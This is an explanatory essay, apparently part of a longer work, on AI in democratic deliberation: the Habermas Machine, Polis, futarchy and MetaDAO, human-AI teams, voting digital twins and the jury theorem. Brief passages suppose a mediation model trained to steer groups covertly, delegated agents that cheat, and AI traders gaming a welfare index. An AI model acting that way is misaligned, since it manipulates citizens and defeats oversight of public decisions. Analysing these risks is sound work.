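*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine mostly on groups of five. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many possible statements for the group. A second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election.

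Suppose the candidate statements on the voting age are "lower it for all elections", "lower it for local elections only" and "keep it at 18". Two members prefer them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth prefers the local option, then the full change. Only one member ranks the local option first, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two in a direct comparison. The *Schulze method*, a voting rule the system can use, therefore selects it. Under this rule, ten near-identical versions of a statement also don't split its vote.

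After this simulated election, the members ranked the best candidate statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The models used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members ranked again. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The team trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

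The advantage is real but modest, and the mediators were amateurs. The comparison also left out the round of criticism, in which a professional might do especially well. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges rated them clearer and more informative, but not significantly different in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

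The team also measured whether groups became less divided, using the gap between the percentages of members on each side. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, for example from 20 in a three-to-two split to 60 in a four-to-one split. The gap grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 23% to 39%.

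Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so the mediated statement seems to matter. But it may not matter much that a machine wrote it, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

Members preferred the statement revised in response to their criticisms over the first one in 64 to 68% of comparisons. The team suspected that people might like the revision just because they had worked on it, so it ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine wrote some of the new statements without using them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

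The statements also represented minorities fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, and the statements revised after the criticisms gave them 36%. But members' own views were somewhat more likely to shift towards the majority than away from it.

Finally, the team recruited 200 people representative of the British population for three weekly online sessions, and found similar effects. Agreement that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, and agreement that it should try to have fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Neither side of the Brexit debate gained support. The sessions left out the expert briefings that real citizens' assemblies usually start with.

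### Follow-up work and criticism

These are early results from small groups in one country, using a language model that was already old when the paper appeared. The team suggested that hundreds of people could deliberate together this way, but had not tried it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, discusses how such a system might fit into democracy. It adds no new trial and notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well these tools perform.

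Comparing different tools on the same people would help most. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial that did this for summaries of opinion. A nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method, which selects statements by formal voting rules, than by one from Polis.

People using the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back for the next round, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes removing this burden by having AI representatives deliberate for them. This would go much further than mediation, because people would no longer do the arguing themselves.

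Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not say people should structure deliberation to produce consensus. A system that optimises for endorsement may therefore miss the free reasoning between people that he valued. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

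Tessler and colleagues had replied to part of this objection in 2024, arguing that a group statement can record a disagreement and that members may endorse it because it describes the debate fairly. For example, five people could all approve a statement saying that they want to protect manual workers from a higher pension age but remain divided about everyone else. Such a statement is useful to a minister. But nobody in the experiment had to persuade or answer anyone else, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. The objection therefore seems stronger against using the machine instead of a meeting than against using it to prepare one.

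### Who chooses what people discuss

On Polis, the convener writes the question and the opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's sample. Participants can widen the debate by submitting their own statements. Someone who thought Taiwan should scrap its taxi rules could have said so in 2015, even though the question was whether Uber should obey them. But the convener can reject statements, and the software doesn't notify the people who wrote them. Conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although large conversations account for much of this and the share in a typical conversation was lower.

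Even an accepted statement may not reach many people. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available. The software chooses which statements to show, and its formula favours those that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise identical one that everyone rejects. This probably makes participants more comfortable, but it makes a conversation look more harmonious than the public is. A software bug switched the formula off from March 2025 to July 2026.

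Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had less say over the agenda. A language model suggested the questions, and the researchers removed those that might provoke offensive comments. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a government that used the same filter could keep its most awkward subjects off the agenda.

### Who can check the result

Anyone with the published data can count the votes in a Polis conversation, but checking the groups is harder. The software updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported data. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, he got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. His numbers aren't necessarily better, but group-informed consensus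 depends on the groups, so a minister who cites it is relying partly on groupings that outsiders can't reproduce. Gelauff advises conveners to do their own analysis once voting has closed.

Statistical guesswork can add to the problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that it is common to infer how people would have voted on statements they haven't seen. The more votes a system infers, the more of the apparent agreement comes from predictions instead of actual votes.

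Members of a Habermas Machine group can easily see whether a statement fits their own opinion, but they can't tell whether it is fair to the other four members, because they all wrote their opinions in private. Publishing the opinions without names would let them check, but few people would read them all if there were a thousand contributors.

The volunteers at vTaiwan use language models to summarise what each camp thinks and then have participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. At one event, they used AI to remove offensive wording from people's statements, and it changed the meaning. The Chinese word for "driver" can also mean someone who withdraws money for fraudsters, and the AI replaced it with a phrase about the "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. A vote on the summaries can catch this kind of error if the people whose words the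 AI changed are still there to vote.

### Whether a model can steer a group

Members of a Habermas Machine group choose between statements the model has written. In the example about the voting age, the local option could not have won if the model hadn't drafted it. Whoever controls the model can therefore influence the outcome without altering any votes, by training it to draft compromises that all slightly favor one side.

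Tessler and colleagues looked for accidental bias of this kind and found no sign that groups moved towards a position because the machine's statements leaned that way. They also found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a small bias. Software estimated how far each text leaned, and its estimates explained only about 41% of the variation in how members rated their own positions. And in a group that includes both extremes, almost any statement falls within the range. The study didn't test how well someone could steer a group deliberately.

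A biased model used to mediate a hundred groups would push them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of a hundred human mediators may partly cancel out. The result could easily be mistaken for a spontaneous national consensus. Stronger language models would probably write better compromises, but they might also be better at making a biased statement sound like a compromise. Using several models from different developers would help, as would letting group members add their own statements to the ballot.

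The rule for combining rankings is easier to inspect. Tessler and colleagues point out that it could be changed to give minorities more weight. That is a political choice, which a parliament could make openly or a ministry could make quietly by changing a setting.

### Whether governments have to act on the outcome

Officials are at little risk of losing control to these systems, because they can ignore the result or stop using the software, as Taiwan's government largely did with vTaiwan. The public has much less control. Noveck gives a similar example from Spain, where Madrid's online platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups, but only one of the 28,000 proposals residents submitted became policy.

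A law that forced governments to adopt the results would create a different problem. The people who join an online conversation are seldom typical of the population, and fifty well-educated volunteers have no right to make rules for everyone else. It would be easier to defend a law that left the decision to officials but required them to respond to the results, with reasons, by a fixed date.

The Swiss city of Winterthur has gone further on a small scale. It invites randomly selected residents to join a committee that awards its culture grants. Yang and Bachmann helped the 2024 committee use a voting rule called the *Method of Equal Shares*, which gives each member an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. If ten members have 10,000 francs each, four of them can fund a project that costs 30,000 by paying 7,500 each, even if the other six don't want it.

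The committee let the algorithm allocate half the money and settled the rest by discussion. The algorithm selected 18 projects and the members selected another 17, for a total of 381,500 francs. The members had decided how much to leave to the algorithm and could see on a screen how changing the budget would change the list. This gave them more control than most participants in vTaiwan had, though the stakes were much lower than in a national law on taxis.

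## Futarchy: choosing policies by betting markets

The Winterthur committee used a formula to allocate half its budget, but the formula only combined the members' own votes on which projects to fund. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government, *futarchy*, in which citizens and their representatives would choose only the country's goals, and betting markets would determine the policies for reaching them.

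Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, argues that democracies, for lack of knowledge, often adopt policies that hurt most voters, even when somebody could have warned them. Betting markets reward people for supplying such knowledge, and those who bet on false beliefs lose money. He notes that betting markets on American presidential elections beat the major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. He admits that no study had compared markets with academic research.

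Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards. Whenever market prices clearly implied that a proposal would raise expected welfare, it would become law without approval from a minister or parliament. In Hanson's version, people with money at stake still make the forecasts, so only the step from forecast to law is automatic.

### How a policy would pass

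Suppose the representatives have defined welfare as an index from 0 to 100, which an agency will measure in ten years. Someone proposes replacing the tax on house sales with a tax on land. Two markets open, and in both a contract pays $1 for each point on the index. Trades in the "adopt" market count only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the "reject" market count only if it doesn't.

If the price settles at $64 in the adopt market and $61 in the reject market, traders expect the land tax to raise the index by three points, and the tax becomes law. Everyone who traded in the reject market gets their money back. Maria, who bought an adopt contract at $62, gains $5 if the index later reaches 67 and loses $2 if it reaches only 60. Because the tax was adopted, nobody can check whether $61 was a good forecast of the index without it.

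Hanson sketches a cautious version of the rule. Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, and would get $1 million back if it passed. A policy would pass only if the price difference was at least twice the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. In case today's definition of welfare contains a mistake, another market could veto the policy by forecasting that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later.

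### Whether prices show what a policy causes

The adopt price forecasts how the country will do if the policy passes. This can differ from what the policy would cause, because the decision to adopt it may reveal something about the world. For example, a government might be considering a bank rescue, while traders think there is an 80% chance that the banks are sound:

| Welfare index | Banks sound (80%) | Banks failing (20%) | Average |
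|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 69 | 55 | 66.2 |
| No rescue | 70 | 40 | 64 |

Based on what the traders know, a rescue is worth 2.2 points. But suppose ministers have seen the banks' books and will order a rescue only if the banks are failing. A rescue would then show that the banks were failing, so traders would pay $55 in the rescue market and $70 in the no-rescue market. Those prices make it look as if a rescue would leave the country 15 points worse off.

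Hanson calls this *decision selection bias* and proposes two remedies in his 2007 paper. One is to let officials who know about the banks trade, so that prices reflect what they know. The other is to let the market make the decision, so that a rescue no longer reveals what ministers have read.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, replies that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem, because a decision would then reveal what other traders had found out. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which has a 59% chance of being true, or always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin, and the coin whose contracts have the higher price when trading closes is flipped. Those contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are void.

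Coin A is the better choice, but traders have reason to bid more for B if they might learn which side it always lands on before trading closes. If B always lands heads, its price rises and its buyers profit. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, nobody flips it, and its buyers get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and according to Dynomight, traders bid B far above A.

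In that experiment everyone learned the truth about B a day before trading closed, so the final prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a version in which, each day, trading is as likely to close as the truth about B is to come out. Until one of these happens, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, so if trading closes first, the rule picks the worse coin. That coin can be worse by much more than one percentage point. Under the same rules, a B with only a 45% chance of heads would trade at about 62 cents and still be chosen over A.

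In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. He proposes an announced, short trading period just before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, also suggests rejecting a random 5% of the proposals that the market has approved. This should give good estimates of what happens without a policy, but he concedes that the adopt price could still be biased. A more thorough remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honest forecasts, whereas a partly random rule can reward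 them. *Replication Markets* (2020) uses this approach to choose which scientific studies to repeat, and scales up the payoffs on unlikely choices. If a study has a 5% chance of selection, bets on it pay 20 times as much if it is selected. Repeating an uninteresting study does little harm, but a government using this method would occasionally have to pass a law that traders expected to make people worse off.

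Hanson's remedies seem workable for a tax reform with a fixed decision date and public facts. They suit emergencies much less well, because ministers hold secret information, news arrives hourly, and nobody knows when the decision will come. Futarchy may therefore be least reliable in the crises that are expected to push governments towards machine decision-making.

### Manipulation, thin trading and a single number

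A rich company might try to get a policy adopted by pushing up its price. Hanson replies that other traders will bet against anyone they suspect of this, and that the chance to win a manipulator's money attracts better-informed traders. He cites laboratory experiments, some from papers he co-wrote, and field studies in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

This defence is weaker when the manipulator wants to stop a policy. A property company that dislikes the land tax could sell adopt contracts at $60 when they are worth $64. If that keeps the price low enough, the tax fails, the trades are void and the company loses nothing. The traders who bought at $60 were right but also gain nothing, so they have less reason to oppose the company. Hanson replies that a late surge of buying could always get the policy adopted, and the company would then lose money on its trades. Even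 a trader with no stake in the outcome can have a reason to mislead. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader may profit by causing the worse option to be chosen.

Markets with few traders have erratic prices, so they might approve a bad policy by accident. Hanson thinks an important market can't stay short of traders for long, because people with an interest in the policy will trade and speculators will come to trade against them. For small decisions, he would have the national market approve a general policy, such as building any stadium that traders in a separate market expect to be profitable. Many traders could estimate a stadium's ticket sales, even though none could detect its effect on national welfare.

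The hardest part may be stating welfare as one number. Hanson would start with something like national income and let representatives add leisure, health, the environment or a penalty for violations of rights. One of his formulas adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes. Two regions with incomes of 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20, and regions with 144 and 64 also score 12 + 8 = 20. So if both regions start at 100, a policy that takes 36 from one must add at least 44 to the other to keep the score from falling. Representatives could argue about whether that is fair without knowing anything about tax policy.

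But markets would favour any policy that raises the measured number, even if the rise came from a flaw in the measure. If the index counts hospital waiting lists, a rule that removes patients after six months would look like progress. Hanson accepts this risk but says that any policy based on statistics runs it, and that businesses manage it when they reward staff for measured results. Representatives could also abuse the definition by giving points for building a particular road, and Hanson would rely on courts and public disapproval to prevent this. Values and beliefs are therefore harder to separate than his slogan implies. A further objection, which Hanson records in *Hewitt on Futarchy*, is Paul Hewitt's doubt that markets can forecast a measure based on 20 or more years of future statistics.

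### MetaDAO

No country has tried futarchy, but some online organisations have. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) keeps its money and many of its rules in software on a blockchain, and its members hold tradable tokens, somewhat like shares. DAOs usually decide by token votes, which suffer from voter apathy and domination by large holders. MetaDAO, launched in November 2023 on the Solana blockchain, uses markets instead of votes to make its own decisions and those of other projects. It has handled at least 96 proposals from 14 organisations.

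MetaDAO leaves out the vote on values. It judges proposals by the price of the organisation's own token, which traders can buy on condition that a proposal passes or on condition that it fails. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* gives three days as the default trading period. Each organisation sets how far the average "pass" price must exceed the average "fail" price, and a limit on how fast the average can move makes last-minute attempts to shift it less effective. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a required gap of 3%, so if the fail price averages $5.00, a proposal passes with an average pass price of $5.20 but not $5.10. The article also warns that the method suits only decisions big enough to move the token price.

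The proposals have included building a new product and destroying 99% of the treasury, according to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*. The market can also reject proposals from the people who run the organisation. MetaDAO's own team proposed selling two venture firms $6 million of new tokens for 30–40% less than the market price, and The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the proposal failed.

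Little money has been traded in futarchy's decision markets. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* put total trading at about $2.26 million from May 2024 to the time of the report. Public prediction markets now trade billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Galaxy counted 1,648 participants over four votes at one project, Sanctum, though some may have taken part in the hope of getting free tokens. Other organisations kept ordinary voting alongside the markets.

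MetaDAO grew quickly in late 2025. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight futarchy organisations, up from two, and $2.51 million in fees that quarter. MetaDAO also began moving part of each organisation's ordinary trading funds into the decision markets to make them more liquid. But revenue fell to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. The report also describes a competitor, Umia, that is copying the model on other blockchains.

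The most disputed case is Ranger Finance, a trading platform that raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. On 3 March, token holders accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue and proposed closing the treasury and returning the money. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pool, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*. Supporters said the market had protected investors, while critics said it had let uninformed traders produce a bad result.

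By May the company was closing. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that its co-founder Barrett Williams said employees and suppliers "went unpaid". He blamed the liquidation, delayed funding and a hack at a partner firm. Under MetaDAO's rule, traders had judged whether a payout would be worth more to token holders than the company's prospects, so unpaid wages mattered only if they affected the token price. SolanaFloor also reports that the founders had declined to trade on an earlier proposal, a $2 million buyback of Ranger's tokens. Hanson wants insiders to trade so that prices reflect what they know, although abstaining may look honourable.

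People keep some power to intervene. Blockworks describes a group of six keyholders, any three of whom can remove or cancel proposals that cannot otherwise execute. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such systems need human reviewers because a proposer can push the pass price above the fail price without creating any matching value.

MetaDAO shows that organisations can run on futarchy and that the markets can produce decisions that a founding team opposes. We can't judge from it whether the markets choose well, because nobody can observe what a token would have been worth under the rejected option.

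### When machines do the forecasting

AI systems could make futarchy cheaper. If a trader can earn $200 by correcting the price of a minor proposal, but studying the proposal takes $1,000 of an analyst's time, no human will do it. A program that can study it for $5 would make a profit, so markets could price far more policies than human traders have time to read about. Nobody needs to know in advance whether the AI forecasters are any good, because bad ones lose money. However, if bets on national welfare settle after ten years, a bad forecaster could influence laws for a decade before its losses become clear.

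Hanson's defence against manipulation also assumes that somebody will notice a wrong price and bet against it. If most of the money is bet using the same few models, their shared errors may leave nobody to bet against a wrong price.

If AI systems wrote the proposals and did the trading, people would keep less control, even if the prices were very accurate. With human traders, somebody has at least thought about a policy and risked money on it, but with AI systems a law could take effect before any person had read it. The price wouldn't show people why the law was a good idea, which makes its legitimacy doubtful too. Representatives would still define welfare, but machines could search thousands of policies for one that raises the welfare index without helping anybody. The veto market would help only if its traders, probably also machines, predicted that representatives would object.

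A government could avoid most of this by treating the prices as advice and letting parliament decide, which would be machine assistance. Dynomight favours this use of conditional markets, as one piece of evidence to treat sceptically. But the bias in the bank example arose because the decision-makers knew things the traders didn't, and Hanson's remedies were to let the market decide or to have insiders trade. So a parliament that wants reliable prices and the final say would have to let its best-informed officials bet on its decisions.

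## Merging human and machine judgement

A parliament that used market prices as advice would still debate and vote on each bill. Other proposals join people and machines more closely, in the hope that they will decide better together than either could alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces this hope to Joseph Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist who wrote about a "man-computer symbiosis" in the 1960s. The proposals now range from giving officials a model's advice, to letting software vote on a citizen's behalf, to connecting brains to computers with implants.

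### Teams of people and machines

Suppose a clerk working alone decides 70 of 100 benefit claims correctly, a program working alone gets 85 right, and the clerk with the program's advice gets 80 right. The advice helps the clerk, but the program alone makes five fewer mistakes than the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term *human augmentation* when a team beats the person alone, and *synergy* only when it also beats the machine alone.

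A meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in average scores by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, teams of people and machines scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the person or machine alone, whichever was better. On a test where scores typically vary by ten points, the team would score about six points higher than the person and about two points lower than the better of the two.

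In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the team's success depended on the person knowing when to trust the machine. In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. In another set with the same design and equally accurate software, people identified birds from photographs, and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. Across all the experiments, teams did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and worse than the machine alone by 0.54 when the machine was.

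If this pattern holds, an official's judgement adds most in work where the machine is weaker, and begins to reduce accuracy as the machine improves. Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve an official. Where the law requires a person to decide, an agency only needs to know whether the machine helps that person, and it usually does.

The type of work matters too. Teaming up hurt performance when the task was to choose between fixed options and seemed to help when it was to create something, such as a text or an image, though the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the job in advance. An office could do this by having software check the dates on a claim while the clerk judges whether the applicant's story is credible.

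Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain, so there was still hope that better models would make better partners. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner, by 0.35. This loss is too close to the earlier estimate to show that teams have got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either. Dividing the work was again associated with better results.

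The new analysis has two weaknesses. AI agents found the 420 papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Also, only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons measured the machine alone, which is necessary for detecting synergy.

Individual studies fit the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, barely more than the 74% for doctors without it, even though the model alone scored 92%.

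Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to have people and a model each answer the questions they were better at. The tasks included checking facts, reading long documents and detecting deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on another 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised the score to about 78%. Their method, which compared how confident the person and the model were, reached 69.3%. It failed to do better because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

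The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy improved too little to rule out chance.

A later, larger study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. It found that people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. For example, suppose a program gets 80 of 100 cases right. An official working alone might get 60 of those 80 right, plus eight of the 20 that the program gets wrong, for a total of 68. With the program's help, the official might get 76 of the 80 and four of the 20 right, for a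 total of 80. The official now makes fewer mistakes but lets 16 of the program's errors through instead of 12, which matters for any law that relies on people to catch them.

People might work better with AI if they learned afterwards whether their own judgement or the AI's had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers from the 2024 analysis. It found that AI explanations were associated with synergy when participants also learned the correct answers, and with losses when they didn't. This finding is tentative because the studies differed in other ways too. Such feedback would be hard for government offices to provide. A clerk who wrongly refuses a claim learns of the mistake only if the applicant appeals, and few applicants in the Dutch benefits case did.

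### A digital twin that votes

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed *augmented democracy* in 2018. Every citizen would have a *digital twin*, a program that predicts how that citizen would vote on each bill before parliament. Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy* that the citizen would fill in questionnaires and correct the twin's wrong predictions, and could also share information such as reading habits. The citizen would choose the twin's algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. To prevent one company from holding everybody's data, people would keep their own, much as they can choose between email providers.

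Hidalgo thinks that direct democracy fails because citizens can't give it enough attention, and that another voting website won't fix this. Chile's Senador Virtual let citizens vote on Senate bills for more than a decade, but each bill attracted only a few thousand votes. Digital twins could vote on hundreds of bills while their owners did other things.

He wants unofficial trials with no effect on policy, not a replacement for parliament, and he said at the time that the technology wasn't ready. He also describes a dial with the present system at one end, where every twin copies the votes of its owner's representative. Turning the dial gives more decisions to twins that predict what their owners want. If those votes counted, this would be delegation, because a law could pass without any citizen having considered it.

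The obvious test of a twin is whether it votes as its owner would. Gudiño-Rosero used data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. He trained language models on half the participants and used them to predict the other half's choices. The four best models were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were generally more accurate than assuming that left-wing people want everything in Lula's programme and conservatives want everything in Bolsonaro's.

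The models were given only facts such as a person's age, education and political leaning, plus other people's choices, so they weren't quite twins. All six models tested predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted than what each person wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding the best models' predictions for other participants raised this to around 75%. That is a good result for an opinion poll, but people may not be reassured by a twin that gets a quarter of their votes wrong.

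Studies disagree about whether extra personal data makes a twin more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a study in which twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on questions from a large American social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on questions unlike those in their data and reports almost no benefit from rich personal data, with an accuracy of 0.748 against 0.746 for demographics alone. New bills often raise questions that citizens have never been asked, so the second result seems the better guide to how a twin would vote. A twin that gains so little from its owner's personal data represents people like the owner more than the owner as an individual.

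### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Twins can misread many citizens without changing the result of a vote, as long as they misread the same share of each side. Suppose 52% of citizens favour a bill and the twins get 15% of people on each side wrong. The twins' vote is 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15, or 51.4% in favour, and the bill still passes. If the twins instead misread 10% of supporters and 5% of opponents, they are right about 92% of citizens, up from 85%, but support comes out at 49.2% and the bill fails.

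Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found uneven errors when they gave two language models the profiles of people who had voted in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models matched about 85% of individual votes, but their estimates of a party's support within some groups were off by ten points or more. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the model repeated the same mistake each time.

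An instruction to be fair didn't help either, and it doubled the error for one group. Removing some facts from the profiles did help. Without the voter's gender, the largest error for men or women fell by 22% with one model and 42% with the other, presumably because the models had relied on stereotypes. But removing race made the average error over 40% larger. Nobody could have guessed beforehand which facts to leave out, so the organisers of a real system would have to keep comparing the twins' votes with those of actual people.

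The voting method can limit the damage when AI wrongly predicts how people would vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examined votes on public projects in which AI stood in for people who had not voted. Wrong predictions could change the outcome much more under ordinary majority voting than under methods designed to spread influence more fairly.

### How people use an agent that acts for them

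Citizens may also behave differently when software acts for them. Researchers have studied this in *collective-risk games*, in which players who fail to reach a shared target may lose what they have left. For instance, six players might have €40 each and need to put €120 into a common fund, though each would prefer that the others pay.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which players either chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. Groups reached their target significantly more often with agents than when players made their own decisions during the game. One likely reason is that an agent commits its owner to a plan. A player who sees someone else pay nothing in the first round may angrily stop paying, whereas an agent keeps following its instructions.

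But the gains were very unequal. In the example, a group can succeed even if three members pay everything they have and three pay nothing. This may explain why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. Other experiments in the review found that delegation makes dishonesty more likely, because people prefer an agent that cheats without being openly asked to. The stakes in these games were small, but a flood defence that several towns must pay for has much the same structure.

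Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents on a task closer to politics. Each of 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most people preferred joining the discussion themselves. Sending an agent came second and closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single AI and joining in. Nobody discussed the budget with other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a public meeting.

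Before that, the team ran almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents instructed to write long messages or be less cooperative had more influence over the budget. Speaking later and stating preferences in numbers also increased influence, though exaggerated numbers worked less well than honest ones. The underlying model mattered too. A citizen who can afford a better model and knows how to instruct it could therefore have more than one person's share of influence. Fixing the message length and giving everyone the same model would reduce this advantage, but a shared model creates a different problem.

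### The jury theorem and the shared adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a group can be more reliable than its members. His *jury theorem* applies to a choice between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, greater than half, and that the voters' errors are *independent*, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

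With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, already better than any one of them. For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is:

probability of a correct majority = the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

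C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. With 101 voters at 60%, the result is about 98%.

Now give them all an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time. Every voter who follows it becomes a better judge, but if all 101 do so, they are right and wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. It doesn't take unanimous obedience to cause this loss:

| Voters who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
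|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 101 | 80% |

When 40 people in a group of 101 follow the model and it is wrong, 51 of the other 61 would have to be right to outvote them, which almost never happens. Following the model is sensible for each of the 40, but together their choices remove the benefit of asking a crowd.

If a shared adviser were right 99% of the time, voters would still do better by following it than by judging independently. But they would have to know how reliable it was on questions nobody had settled yet, and the crowd would no longer be a check on it.

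Hidalgo's marketplace could restore some independence. If the voters split evenly between five models, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Real models probably fall short of this because developers train them on much of the same text. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that agents assigned different political positions drift towards their model's leanings as a debate goes on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and machines may also rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

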